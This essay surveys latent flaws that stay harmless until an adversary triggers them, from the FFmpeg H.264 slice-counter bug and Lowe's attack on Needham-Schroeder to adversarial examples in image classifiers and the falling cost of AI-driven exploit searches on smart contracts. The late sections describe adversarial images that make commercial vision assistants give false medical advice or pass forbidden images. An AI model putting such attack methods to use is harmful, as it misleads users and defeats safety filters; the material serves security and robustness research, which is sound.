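# Flaws that stay harmless until a capable adversary appears

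## What makes a flaw harmless until an adversary appears?

Computer programs, markets and AI systems can contain defects that go unnoticed for years because nobody runs into them in normal use. Such a defect starts to matter when someone who could gain from triggering it goes looking for it. Computer security engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and it has since appeared in image classifiers, game-playing programs and AI agents.

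FFmpeg, the free software that nearly every major video service uses to encode and decode files, contained a well-documented example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a flaw that a model from the AI company Anthropic had found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice is a run of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame. Each entry has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mark an empty position. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and had no upper limit until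 the repair.

Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the slice counter never gets near 65,535, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. When the decoder reaches slice number 65,535 and checks a block at the left edge of the picture, it compares that number with the entry for a position outside the picture. Both are 65,535, so the decoder treats a nonexistent neighbour as part of the slice. It then writes outside the memory reserved for the task and crashes. FFmpeg's changelog records the fix, a check that rejects any slice number of 65,535 or more.

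The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability. Nobody noticed for sixteen years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. According to Anthropic, automated tools had hit the flawed line five million times without catching the problem. The check goes wrong only when the counter has one particular value, so reaching the line was not enough to expose the flaw.

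A latent flaw is a defect that causes little or no harm in ordinary conditions, when nobody is trying to make the system fail, but causes large harm when an adversary triggers it. An adversary is a person or program that searches for a system's failures and triggers them for its own gain. The trigger is the input or situation that turns the flaw into a failure, in this case the frame with 65,536 slices.

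FFmpeg's flaw shows how a flaw can stay harmless, but it is a weaker example of the harm a flaw can do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues did not rate it critical. It let an attacker write a few stray bytes, and they thought it would be hard to exploit. Other latent flaws have caused large losses. In a study of attacks on blockchain programs, Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite the trading application Balancer, which rounded certain numbers in the wrong direction. In November 2025 an attacker used the error to steal more than $120 million.

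### Typical inputs and the worst input

Write f for the system, x for an input, and L(f, x) for the loss that follows when f meets x. Let D describe how often each input turns up in ordinary conditions. Average-case performance, how the system does on typical inputs, corresponds to the expected loss

E_{x∼D} [ L(f, x) ],

which weights the loss on each input by how often that input occurs. Worst-case performance corresponds to

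max_{x∈S} L(f, x),

the largest loss that any input in S can cause, where S is the set of inputs the adversary is able to supply.

The expected loss under D and the maximum loss can differ enormously. Suppose that one input in a trillion causes a loss of $1 million and every other input causes none. The expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a cent per input, and a service that handled a billion inputs a day would wait almost three years, on average, for its first accident. An adversary who knows the input can cause the loss immediately and repeatedly. The maximum loss does not depend on how often the input occurs under D, so the rarity that protects ordinary users does not protect against an attack.

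It is tempting to treat an attack as one more change of conditions, like a move from studio footage to phone video. Such a change replaces D with some other distribution D′, and D′ comes from the world. Phone makers do not choose the number of slices in a frame with FFmpeg's table in mind. The adversary's input is

x*(f) = argmax_{x∈S} L(f, x),

and f appears inside it. If the system changes, the input changes as well. The frame with 65,536 slices is useless against the repaired decoder, and an attacker would now look for something else. Collecting more varied footage gives a better estimate of how the decoder will do on varied footage, but it will turn up x*(f) only by luck.

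A real adversary seldom finds the trigger that causes the maximum loss. It searches with limited resources and uses the best trigger it finds, so the maximum is an upper bound on the actual loss. A better search brings the actual loss closer to that bound.

In the mid-1990s computer security paper *Programming Satan’s Computer*, Anderson and Needham consider a computer network controlled by an opponent who can alter messages at will. They call it Satan's computer because its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call the more familiar machine, which merely breaks down, Murphy's computer. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that a program on Murphy's computer has to withstand random errors and mistakes, while one on Satan's computer has to withstand an intelligent opponent who repeatedly arranges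 the worst failure at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night, while its mainframes were busy. The bank stored each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. The machine held the key, so it could check the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number on the same strip. This made no difference for honest customers, since both belonged to them, and a worn or damaged strip would most likely only have caused the card to be rejected. Then a criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank had to move to fully online processing.

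Experts do not reliably catch such flaws by reading a design, even when the system is very small. The protocols that computers use to identify one another may involve only two to five messages. In one that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, Alice sends Bob a signed and dated key for their conversation, but the signed part does not mention Bob. Bob can therefore remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part again for Charlie, and pass himself off as Alice while the date remains valid. Abadi noticed this in 1994, twelve years later. A weakness in a protocol that Needham had helped to publish in 1978 went unnoticed for seventeen years. Anderson and Needham attribute such oversights to the difficulty of imitating a malicious opponent. A designer can check for familiar mistakes, but the opponent may come up with a new one.

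### When an attack pays

A flaw stays harmless unless an adversary can find its trigger, has a way to deliver it to the system, such as uploading a video, and would gain something by using it. A decoder that plays only its owner's home recordings could contain the slice-counting error indefinitely without causing harm.

The gain also has to justify the effort. Let p be the chance that a search ends in a working exploit, G the gain from using it, and C the cost of the search. The attack is worth attempting when

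p × G > C.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar condition in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, which corresponds to G, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. The factor p allows for failed attempts. They note that if a tenth of attempts fail, the attack loses only about a tenth of its value, so an unreliable attacker can still make money. G can also be non-monetary. Curiosity drove the Morris worm, an early attack on the internet, and other attackers have acted from ideology or to steal trade secrets.

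Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, let researchers estimate each term. Xiao and colleagues ran AI agents, in simulation, against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 found a profitable exploit in two of them, so p was about 0.0007. The average exploit brought in $1,847, which makes p × G about $1.30 per contract. One run of the agent cost $1.22 on average, so an attacker would have made an average profit of about eight cents per contract.

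We can now change only C and leave the contracts as they are. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% in about six months, over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models. We will assume that the cost of scanning a contract fell at the same rate before the experiment and continued to do so afterward.

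| | C, cost of one scan | p × G | Expected result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months earlier | $4.10 | $1.30 | loss of $2.80 |
| At the time of the experiment | $1.22 | $1.30 | gain of $0.08 |
| Six months later | $0.36 | $1.30 | gain of $0.94 |

The code did not change from one row to the next. A contract was safe in practice while searching for its flaw cost more than the flaw was likely to yield, and it became a target when searching got cheaper.

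The table is an illustration based on two finds, and the margin in its middle row is thin. The 70.2% comes from Claude models on contracts they exploited, whereas GPT-5 spent most of the $1.22 on contracts that yielded nothing. G also varies with the market. One of the flaws was in a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. Because of a missing keyword, each call credited the caller with extra tokens of the contract's own currency. The agent called the function repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500, but at the market's peak in June the same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000.

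Estimates of C are most likely to be wrong when they leave out failed attempts. The search that exposed the FFmpeg flaw took several hundred runs and about $10,000, and also found several other vulnerabilities. In *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, tosanjay later reported that a cheaper model had flagged the same flaw for under $12 without seeing the source code. But tosanjay already knew the flaw existed, refined the tool's rules after a first attempt fell short, and got a result that the tool marked as plausible and unverified. Someone who didn't know about the flaw would have to pay for the whole search. Turning a flaw into a working exploit adds further costs, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns against assuming that the price of a finished exploit falls to the cost of running a model.

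C also differs between adversaries. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test on contracts with real vulnerabilities, an attempted attack cost $0.37 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and $14.92 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cheaper model scored higher, at 36.6% against 20.2%. A defender has to plan for the adversary who finds the attack most worthwhile, and the number of possible adversaries is growing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) expected the expertise needed to build an exploit to drop sharply as models like Anthropic's became widely available. By August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) had described how a researcher used commercial models and models anyone can download to find new zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

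Obscure software is the most exposed when finding flaws becomes cheaper. In their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but far more than a thousandth as much. A small user base has therefore protected a lot of carelessly written code, and that protection depends on the search for flaws staying expensive.

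### Achilles heels, ordinary bugs and planted flaws

For AI systems the nearest existing definition comes from Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a paper on whether even a superintelligent system might make obviously bad decisions when an opponent sets up the situation. An Achilles heel in Casper's sense has four properties:

- Implantability: design or training can introduce it.
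- Stability: it remains in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes failures in niche situations.
- Subtlety: it does no significant harm to performance in typical situations.

Impairment and subtlety together are another way of describing the gap between the worst case and the average. Stability matters to an adversary because searching for a flaw is less worthwhile if it may be gone before the adversary can use it. Casper's definition is narrower than that of a latent flaw because it counts only errors in how a system reasons about decisions, such as the bets it accepts in certain puzzles from decision theory. FFmpeg's table would not qualify. Casper also concedes that subtlety has limits and that a heel may cause some failures without an adversary.

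Ordinary bugs cause trouble in ordinary conditions, so they usually get fixed. If a decoder crashed on one video in a thousand, its users would complain within hours. Use and testing remove the defects with a high expected loss and leave those with a low one, however bad their worst case. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about the operating systems and browsers that Anthropic's model searched: people have audited that code so often that the remaining bugs are, almost by definition, hard to find. Which bugs count as ordinary depends on how people normally use the software. If video makers began cutting frames into 65,536 slices, the FFmpeg flaw would become an ordinary bug.

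A planted flaw, or backdoor, can look just like a latent one from outside, causing no trouble until the system suddenly fails. They differ in who knows the trigger. A latent flaw arises by accident, so everyone, including its author, has to search for it. Whoever plants a backdoor already knows the trigger, so C is close to zero for that person from the start. The planter can also pick a trigger that no outsider would plausibly guess, such as a long random password. An accidental flaw's trigger follows from how the system works, and in FFmpeg's case anyone who read the code closely enough could have worked it out.

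## Why can a system that almost never fails be made to fail at will?

Engineers usually judge a system by how often it fails. When failures happen by accident, a low rate is a good reason to trust the system, and longer tests and spare parts can lower it further. Both methods help much less when an adversary chooses the input. Some of the best measurements of the difference between accidental and deliberate failures come from image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, because a researcher can calculate a damaging change to a picture and compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

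### What a million clean tests rule out

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and a tester runs it on n inputs drawn at random from the same source. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. The tester can be 95% confident that p lies below the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A million clean tests therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in a million.

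Suppose a program fails on exactly one value of a 32-bit input. There are 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have roughly a 0.02% chance of including the bad one. The tester will almost certainly see no failures and conclude, correctly, that the program fails fewer than 3 times in a million. An adversary who knows the value can make the program fail on the first attempt.

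Longer testing helps when the number of possible inputs is small. A computer that runs a million tests a second can try every 32-bit value in 72 minutes. If the failure depends on a particular pair of 32-bit numbers, the same computer needs more than half a million years to try every pair. An adversary who could only guess would face the same search, but adversaries can often read the code or learn from the system's responses. They also need to succeed only once. In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) points out that an attack may take rare expertise to devise, but almost anyone can launch it once somebody has packaged it.

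Safety engineers found that testing has limits even when there is no adversary. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall a requirement that certain safety-critical systems fail with a probability below one in a billion per hour. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. At NASA, Butler and Finelli also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that the necessary testing is infeasible.

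Many fuzzers improve on blind guessing by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of a program and varying those further. Automated tools still missed the flaw in FFmpeg.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

A failure can also come from thousands of changes, each too small to matter separately. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results:

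s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. For a color picture, the inputs are the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

Let an adversary change each input by at most ε. If η_i is the change to input i, the score changes by the sum of all the products w_iη_i. No product can exceed ε|w_i|, and each reaches that limit when η_i equals ε with the same sign as w_i. The largest possible increase is therefore

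ε (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|).

Compare this with a random change, in which a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by ε. Each product now averages zero and has a variance of ε²w_i². The flips are independent, so the variances add, and the typical change in the score is their square root:

ε √(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²).

If all the weights have the same size w, the chosen change moves the score by nεw and the random one by about √n εw, a ratio of about √n. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the chosen change moves the score about 388 times as far, even though both changes alter every input by exactly ε and differ only in their signs. A standard bound on sums of coin flips shows that fewer than one random pattern of signs in 10^326 would raise the score by even a tenth of the maximum.

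Equal weights are the best case for the adversary. If only k inputs have nonzero weights, and those weights are equal, the ratio falls to √k. A classifier that used only one pixel would respond as strongly to a random change as to a chosen one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made a mistake more likely, and the error rate rose to 99%. The shift was visible, but a person could still read the digits.

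Training on random disturbances gave almost no protection against deliberate ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose pixel values they had raised or lowered at random. It still misclassified 86.2% of deliberately altered pictures, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training. Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced the figure to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult case for the network to train on.

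### Spare copies with the same flaw

A common protection against breakdowns is to run several units and take the majority answer. Suppose three units each fail once in 1,000 runs, independently of one another. With p = 0.001, the chance that at least two fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003.

The vote goes wrong about 3 times in a million, over 300 times less often than a single unit.

If the units are identical copies of one program and their failures depend only on the input, the calculation no longer applies, because all three give the same wrong answer to the same bad input. The vote then fails once in 1,000 runs on ordinary inputs, just like a single copy, and every time on a bad input that the adversary has chosen. Even if only one in a hundred of a unit's failures affects all three at once, the vote goes wrong about 13 times in a million instead of 3.

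Designers try to avoid this by having separate teams write separate versions of the software. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't confirm that such versions fail independently, at least at the low failure rates where independence would matter.

Neural networks often share failures too. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues distorted handwritten digits until one network got all of them wrong, then gave the same digits to a smaller, separately trained network. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them, though random noise about one and a half times as strong caused it no errors. That much overlap is enough for an attacker who can try several pictures.

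Voting becomes harder when no trusted referee counts the votes and the units must agree by exchanging messages. A faulty unit may then send different messages to different units. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. They proved that tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 units, so tolerating even one requires four.

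A commander and two lieutenants are too few to tolerate one traitor. If the first lieutenant receives an order to attack and the second claims to have received an order to retreat, the first cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying. With a third lieutenant, the three can compare the orders they received and follow the majority. The 3f + 1 limit applies only when a lieutenant can misreport an order without detection, so signatures that nobody can forge remove it.

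The proof allows faulty units to behave in any way, including sabotage, but only up to a limit of f faulty units, which a designer has to choose in advance. Ten units can tolerate three faults, but if the units are identical, one exploit can make all ten faulty. Schneider concludes that simple replication makes a system more tolerant of faults without making it more tolerant of attacks. Replication can also make a leak more likely. If three machines hold the same secret and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak rises to almost 3 in 1,000.

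### Why nobody pays for the defense

A company may know that its product has weaknesses and still have no reason to remove them. Say a defense costs $200,000 a year and a successful attack would cost the company $10 million. If the defense works perfectly, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 50. While there are no attackers, even a $100 defense is a waste of money by this calculation, and a competitor that skips it can sell its product sooner or for less.

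Ross Anderson, one of the two engineers who described Satan's computer, argued in a 2001 paper on the economics of security that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulties. Often the party that could prevent a loss does not bear it. If customers bore nine-tenths of the $10 million loss, the company in the example would pay for prevention only if the chance of an attack were at least 1 in 5.

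Anderson's example was disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong. That was nearly impossible, so banks in those three countries grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security.

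The cost of removing flaws also rises as the easy ones disappear. Schneider expects finding the next bug to eventually become prohibitively expensive. If a company has paid to remove 9,000 of 10,000 flaws, an attacker needs to find only one of the remaining 1,000.

Some defenses make the product worse for everybody else. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduce a comparison between an ordinary image classifier and a defended one. The defended classifier was more accurate under attack and less accurate otherwise. Let a be the share of inputs that come from attackers, g the accuracy gained on those inputs, and c the accuracy lost on the rest. The defense improves overall accuracy if

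a × g > (1 − a) × c, or a > c / (c + g).

In that comparison the threshold was 7.1%, which implies that the defense gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost in ordinary use. On this measure, a company that expected one malicious picture in a thousand would do better to leave its classifier undefended. But the measure weights all errors equally, and attackers would concentrate on the most harmful ones.

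### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. The search succeeded for every picture and every network they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a leading network at the time, labeled several altered pictures as ostriches.

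"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" compared random changes to images of handwritten digits with changes chosen to cause errors. Chosen changes with an average size of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still 51% on a sample with random noise of size 1.0, which made the digits barely readable. The paper described adversarial examples as lying in small "pockets" around ordinary pictures, where random sampling rarely finds them.

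Their search required a lengthy optimization for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the network's error responds to each input, then moves every input by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This is the best attack on a linear classifier, as derived above. It only approximates the best attack on a deep network, but one calculation was often enough to fool the network. With ε at 0.1, a network that recognized small color photographs misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

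Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Many networks compute a function made up of linear pieces, and on a strict reading of the theory, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces. The path toward the adversarial version also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The derivation is still correct for linear classifiers, and the attack works on deep networks, but this finding contradicts the strict theory of why it works on them.

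A newer explanation is that networks confidently assign a huge range of pictures to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned at least 90% probability to a chosen class, such as "cat". For a standard network whose inputs have 3,072 values, they estimated that such pictures could vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. A class that extends in nearly every direction will come very close to any given photograph, including photographs of something else.

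Among 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions resisted attacks better, as this explanation predicts. This correlation doesn't prove that fewer dimensions make a network more robust, because a training method that improves robustness might also reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues support a causal link with a simplified geometric model, in which the squared distance from a random picture to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions grows.

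The usual measure of progress is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each color value by up to a fixed amount. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary pictures and a robust accuracy of 0%. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel compiled the results of 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that attacks each model with the same four methods. The most robust models on three sets of pictures achieved the following:

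| Pictures | Largest change per color value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100: small, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet: larger, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

This is a large improvement on zero, but an attacker can still make the best model misclassify about one in five of the ImageNet pictures it would otherwise get right. Robust accuracy is also an upper limit, since nobody can try every permitted change and a better attack may find errors that the four methods missed. All three models come from a single 2024 paper, and RobustBench listed nothing newer when Bunzel collected the results in 2026. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small changes as "largely unsolved"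 after a decade of work. They expect the problem to be even harder for language models, since an attacker can type anything.

Defended models also remain less accurate in ordinary use. Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same design and found average losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the type of attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended one. If the undefended model gets everything wrong under attack, the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of about 7.3%, almost the same as in the 2018 comparison. A company whose classifier is rarely attacked still has little reason to adopt the defense.

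### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that small changes can fool classifiers but doubted that real attackers would bother with them. They looked for a product that an attacker could exploit only with a change nobody could see, and they found no convincing case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate the cropping.

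An attacker may be able to make an image classifier fail without altering any pictures. Any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes will eventually get one wrong, so the attacker can submit one picture after another until that happens. A defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes this easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested one of the strongest defenses of the time, which protected a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They made obvious changes to the background only, leaving the digit legible, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no information about how the classifier worked, drew a line at a random angle across each picture. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

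Their objection is a good reason to doubt that a high score on RobustBench makes a deployed product secure, but it is no reason to worry less about the classifiers themselves. An attacker who may make visible changes can still make tiny ones, so the worst input available to that attacker is at least as bad. Rando and colleagues defend the narrow problem on similar grounds. They argue that resistance to tiny changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient, and that researchers who cannot solve a well-defined version of the problem have little hope of solving a vague one.

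Goodfellow, who was also an author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with his colleagues' argument that a classifier with more ordinary errors should be easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them, repeat them, and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a single altered version of each picture. A random search would have no chance of finding that version, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. Weak opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs by finding a similarly repeatable mistake.

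Since 2018, AI assistants that answer questions about pictures have given attackers a use for invisible changes to those pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that an assistant responded to something other than what its user saw. In one case, a user asked about a medicine that can cause birth defects, and the assistant called it generally safe during pregnancy. A visible change might have warned the user, but this one gave no sign that anything was wrong.

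The attackers had no access to the commercial models' internals. They calculated the changes on publicly available image models, using an attack researchers had known for years, and the changes also worked on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Across hundreds of attempts to make assistants misidentify people or let forbidden images through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. Checking one company's assistant against another's therefore offers less protection than one might expect.

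The method has limits, because an assistant still answers honestly about what it perceives. Zhang and colleagues note that no altered picture would make a model with access to current news name a living person in reply to "who died today?" They instead altered a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire so that the assistant perceived a photograph of a living one. When asked who it was, the assistant gave the name, and anyone who read the answer beside the headline would wrongly conclude that this person had died.

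### The connection with ordinary errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that nobody should find these failures surprising, given how classifiers perform on noisy pictures. Take a linear classifier and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every input of a picture. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

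d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In a picture with 3,072 inputs, the noisy copies typically lie much farther away, at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A classifier that labels 99% of these copies correctly therefore has an error about 24 times closer than the copies are. The gap comes from the square root of the number of inputs, which also made a chosen change so much more effective than a random one.

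Deep networks are not linear, but the formula's predictions were close for most of the test pictures that Ford and colleagues examined. In one case, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The fit is compatible with the evidence that networks consist of many linear pieces, since a surface made of small facets can be nearly flat over a longer distance.

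For pictures that are already noisy, a theorem limits robustness whatever the shape of the set of pictures the network gets wrong. Suppose again that σ is 0.1, and an engineer wants at least half of the noisy pictures to lie more than 1.0 away from any error. The error rate under noise would have to be below about 1 in 10^23, which is too low for any random test to confirm.

This makes ordinary testing more useful than the 32-bit example suggests. A 1% error rate under heavy noise is easy to measure, and it indicates that there are errors much nearer to the original picture. Ford and colleagues applied the test to several published defenses that later attacks had defeated. None had improved accuracy under noise, so this easy test could have exposed them earlier.

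Good results under noise are weaker evidence because the theorem sets a maximum distance to the nearest error but no minimum. Errors may therefore be closer than the noise test implies. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random test inputs. Ford and colleagues also found the reverse, a digit classifier that had become more robust to small chosen changes without doing any better under noise.

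Adversarial errors also differ from errors on ordinary pictures. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared the two on an artificial visual task with known right answers. Ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also found the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, often on pictures that anyone would get right. When the researchers allowed only alterations that produced another realistic picture for the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary mistakes. Most of the adversarial errors had been on pictures the task would never have produced, so a larger ordinary test set would not have included them.

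## What happened to software built for trusted users when attackers arrived?

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for two people to prove their identities to each other over a computer network. It had a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen years and did no harm as long as everyone using the method was honest. Programmers likewise wrote much of the software behind the internet for people they had reason to trust, and others kept using it after that reason was gone. In 2026 AI models began to find thousands of the resulting flaws.

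### Three messages and a missing name

The method relies on public-key encryption. Bob publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, and he keeps the matching key that decrypts it. Write {X}K_B for a text X that only Bob can read, and {X}K_A for one that only Alice can read. Alice and Bob each make up a random number for the occasion, N_A and N_B, too long for anyone to guess. Once they have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

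1. Alice → Bob: {N_A, Alice}K_B
2. Bob → Alice: {N_A, N_B}K_A
3. Alice → Bob: {N_B}K_B

Only Bob could have read N_A in message 1, so when the number comes back, Alice knows that Bob is there. Only Alice could have read N_B in message 2, so when that number comes back, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. They can then calculate a secret key from the two numbers and use it for the rest of the conversation.

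Bob concludes slightly more than message 3 proves. It proves that Alice decrypted message 2, but not that she knew the message came from Bob. In 1995, Gavin Lowe published an attack that uses this gap. Anderson and Needham compare it to a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which they credit to the mathematician John Conway. The player takes on two grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other, and passes each one's moves to the other.

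In Lowe's attack, Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, another user of the network, who turns out to be dishonest.

| | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice → Charlie: {N_A, Alice}K_C | Charlie decrypts the message and learns N_A. |
| 2 | Charlie → Bob: {N_A, Alice}K_B | Charlie encrypts it again for Bob and poses as Alice. |
| 3 | Bob → Charlie: {N_A, N_B}K_A | Bob answers "Alice". Charlie receives the answer but cannot read it. |
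| 4 | Charlie → Alice: {N_A, N_B}K_A | Charlie forwards it unchanged. Alice finds N_A inside and takes it for Charlie's own reply. |
| 5 | Alice → Charlie: {N_B}K_C | Alice returns N_B to Charlie, who can now read it. |
| 6 | Charlie → Bob: {N_B}K_B | Bob accepts Charlie as Alice. |

Charlie never breaks the encryption, because Alice does the decrypting for him. He now knows both numbers that go into the secret key, and if Bob is Alice's bank, Charlie can send it instructions in her name.

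Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to Bob's reply, which becomes {N_A, N_B, Bob}K_A. Alice expects an answer from Charlie, so she stops when she sees Bob's name, and Charlie never learns N_B. Charlie cannot replace the name with his own because he cannot read the message. Between honest users the extra name makes no difference, since Alice already knows whom she wrote to.

### Who counted as an intruder?

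In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson argues that Needham and Schroeder did not make a mistake, because the attack cannot happen under the assumptions of their 1978 paper. Paulson has spent years proving such protocols correct and knew Needham personally. Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could copy, alter, replay or forge any message on the network, and they called this the only safe view. But their intruder had no account of his own. They wanted to serve "principals that choose to communicate securely", where a principal is a participant in the exchange. In the attack, Charlie is a participant with his own key, and Alice chose to talk to him.

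The more pessimistic assumption, that one of the participants may be the enemy, comes from Dolev and Yao's model, which was published five years later and is now standard among security researchers. In the notation for worst-case performance, S is the set of inputs the adversary could send. Needham and Schroeder included everything an outsider could send. Dolev and Yao added everything a registered user could send, which sharply raised the maximum loss even though f stayed the same.

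Paulson says Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the criticism. He agrees with Needham that the method achieves its intended goals, and that it makes no sense to call a design correct or broken without saying what it was for.

That is a fair defense of the paper, but it does little to protect anyone who used the method later. Paulson himself remarks that almost nobody seems to have noticed the stated assumptions. People copied the three messages into textbooks and other designs but left out the sentence about willing participants. Needham seems to have accepted part of the point. In 1995 he and Anderson included his own method in their collection of failures and advised designers to be very careful in stating goals and assumptions.

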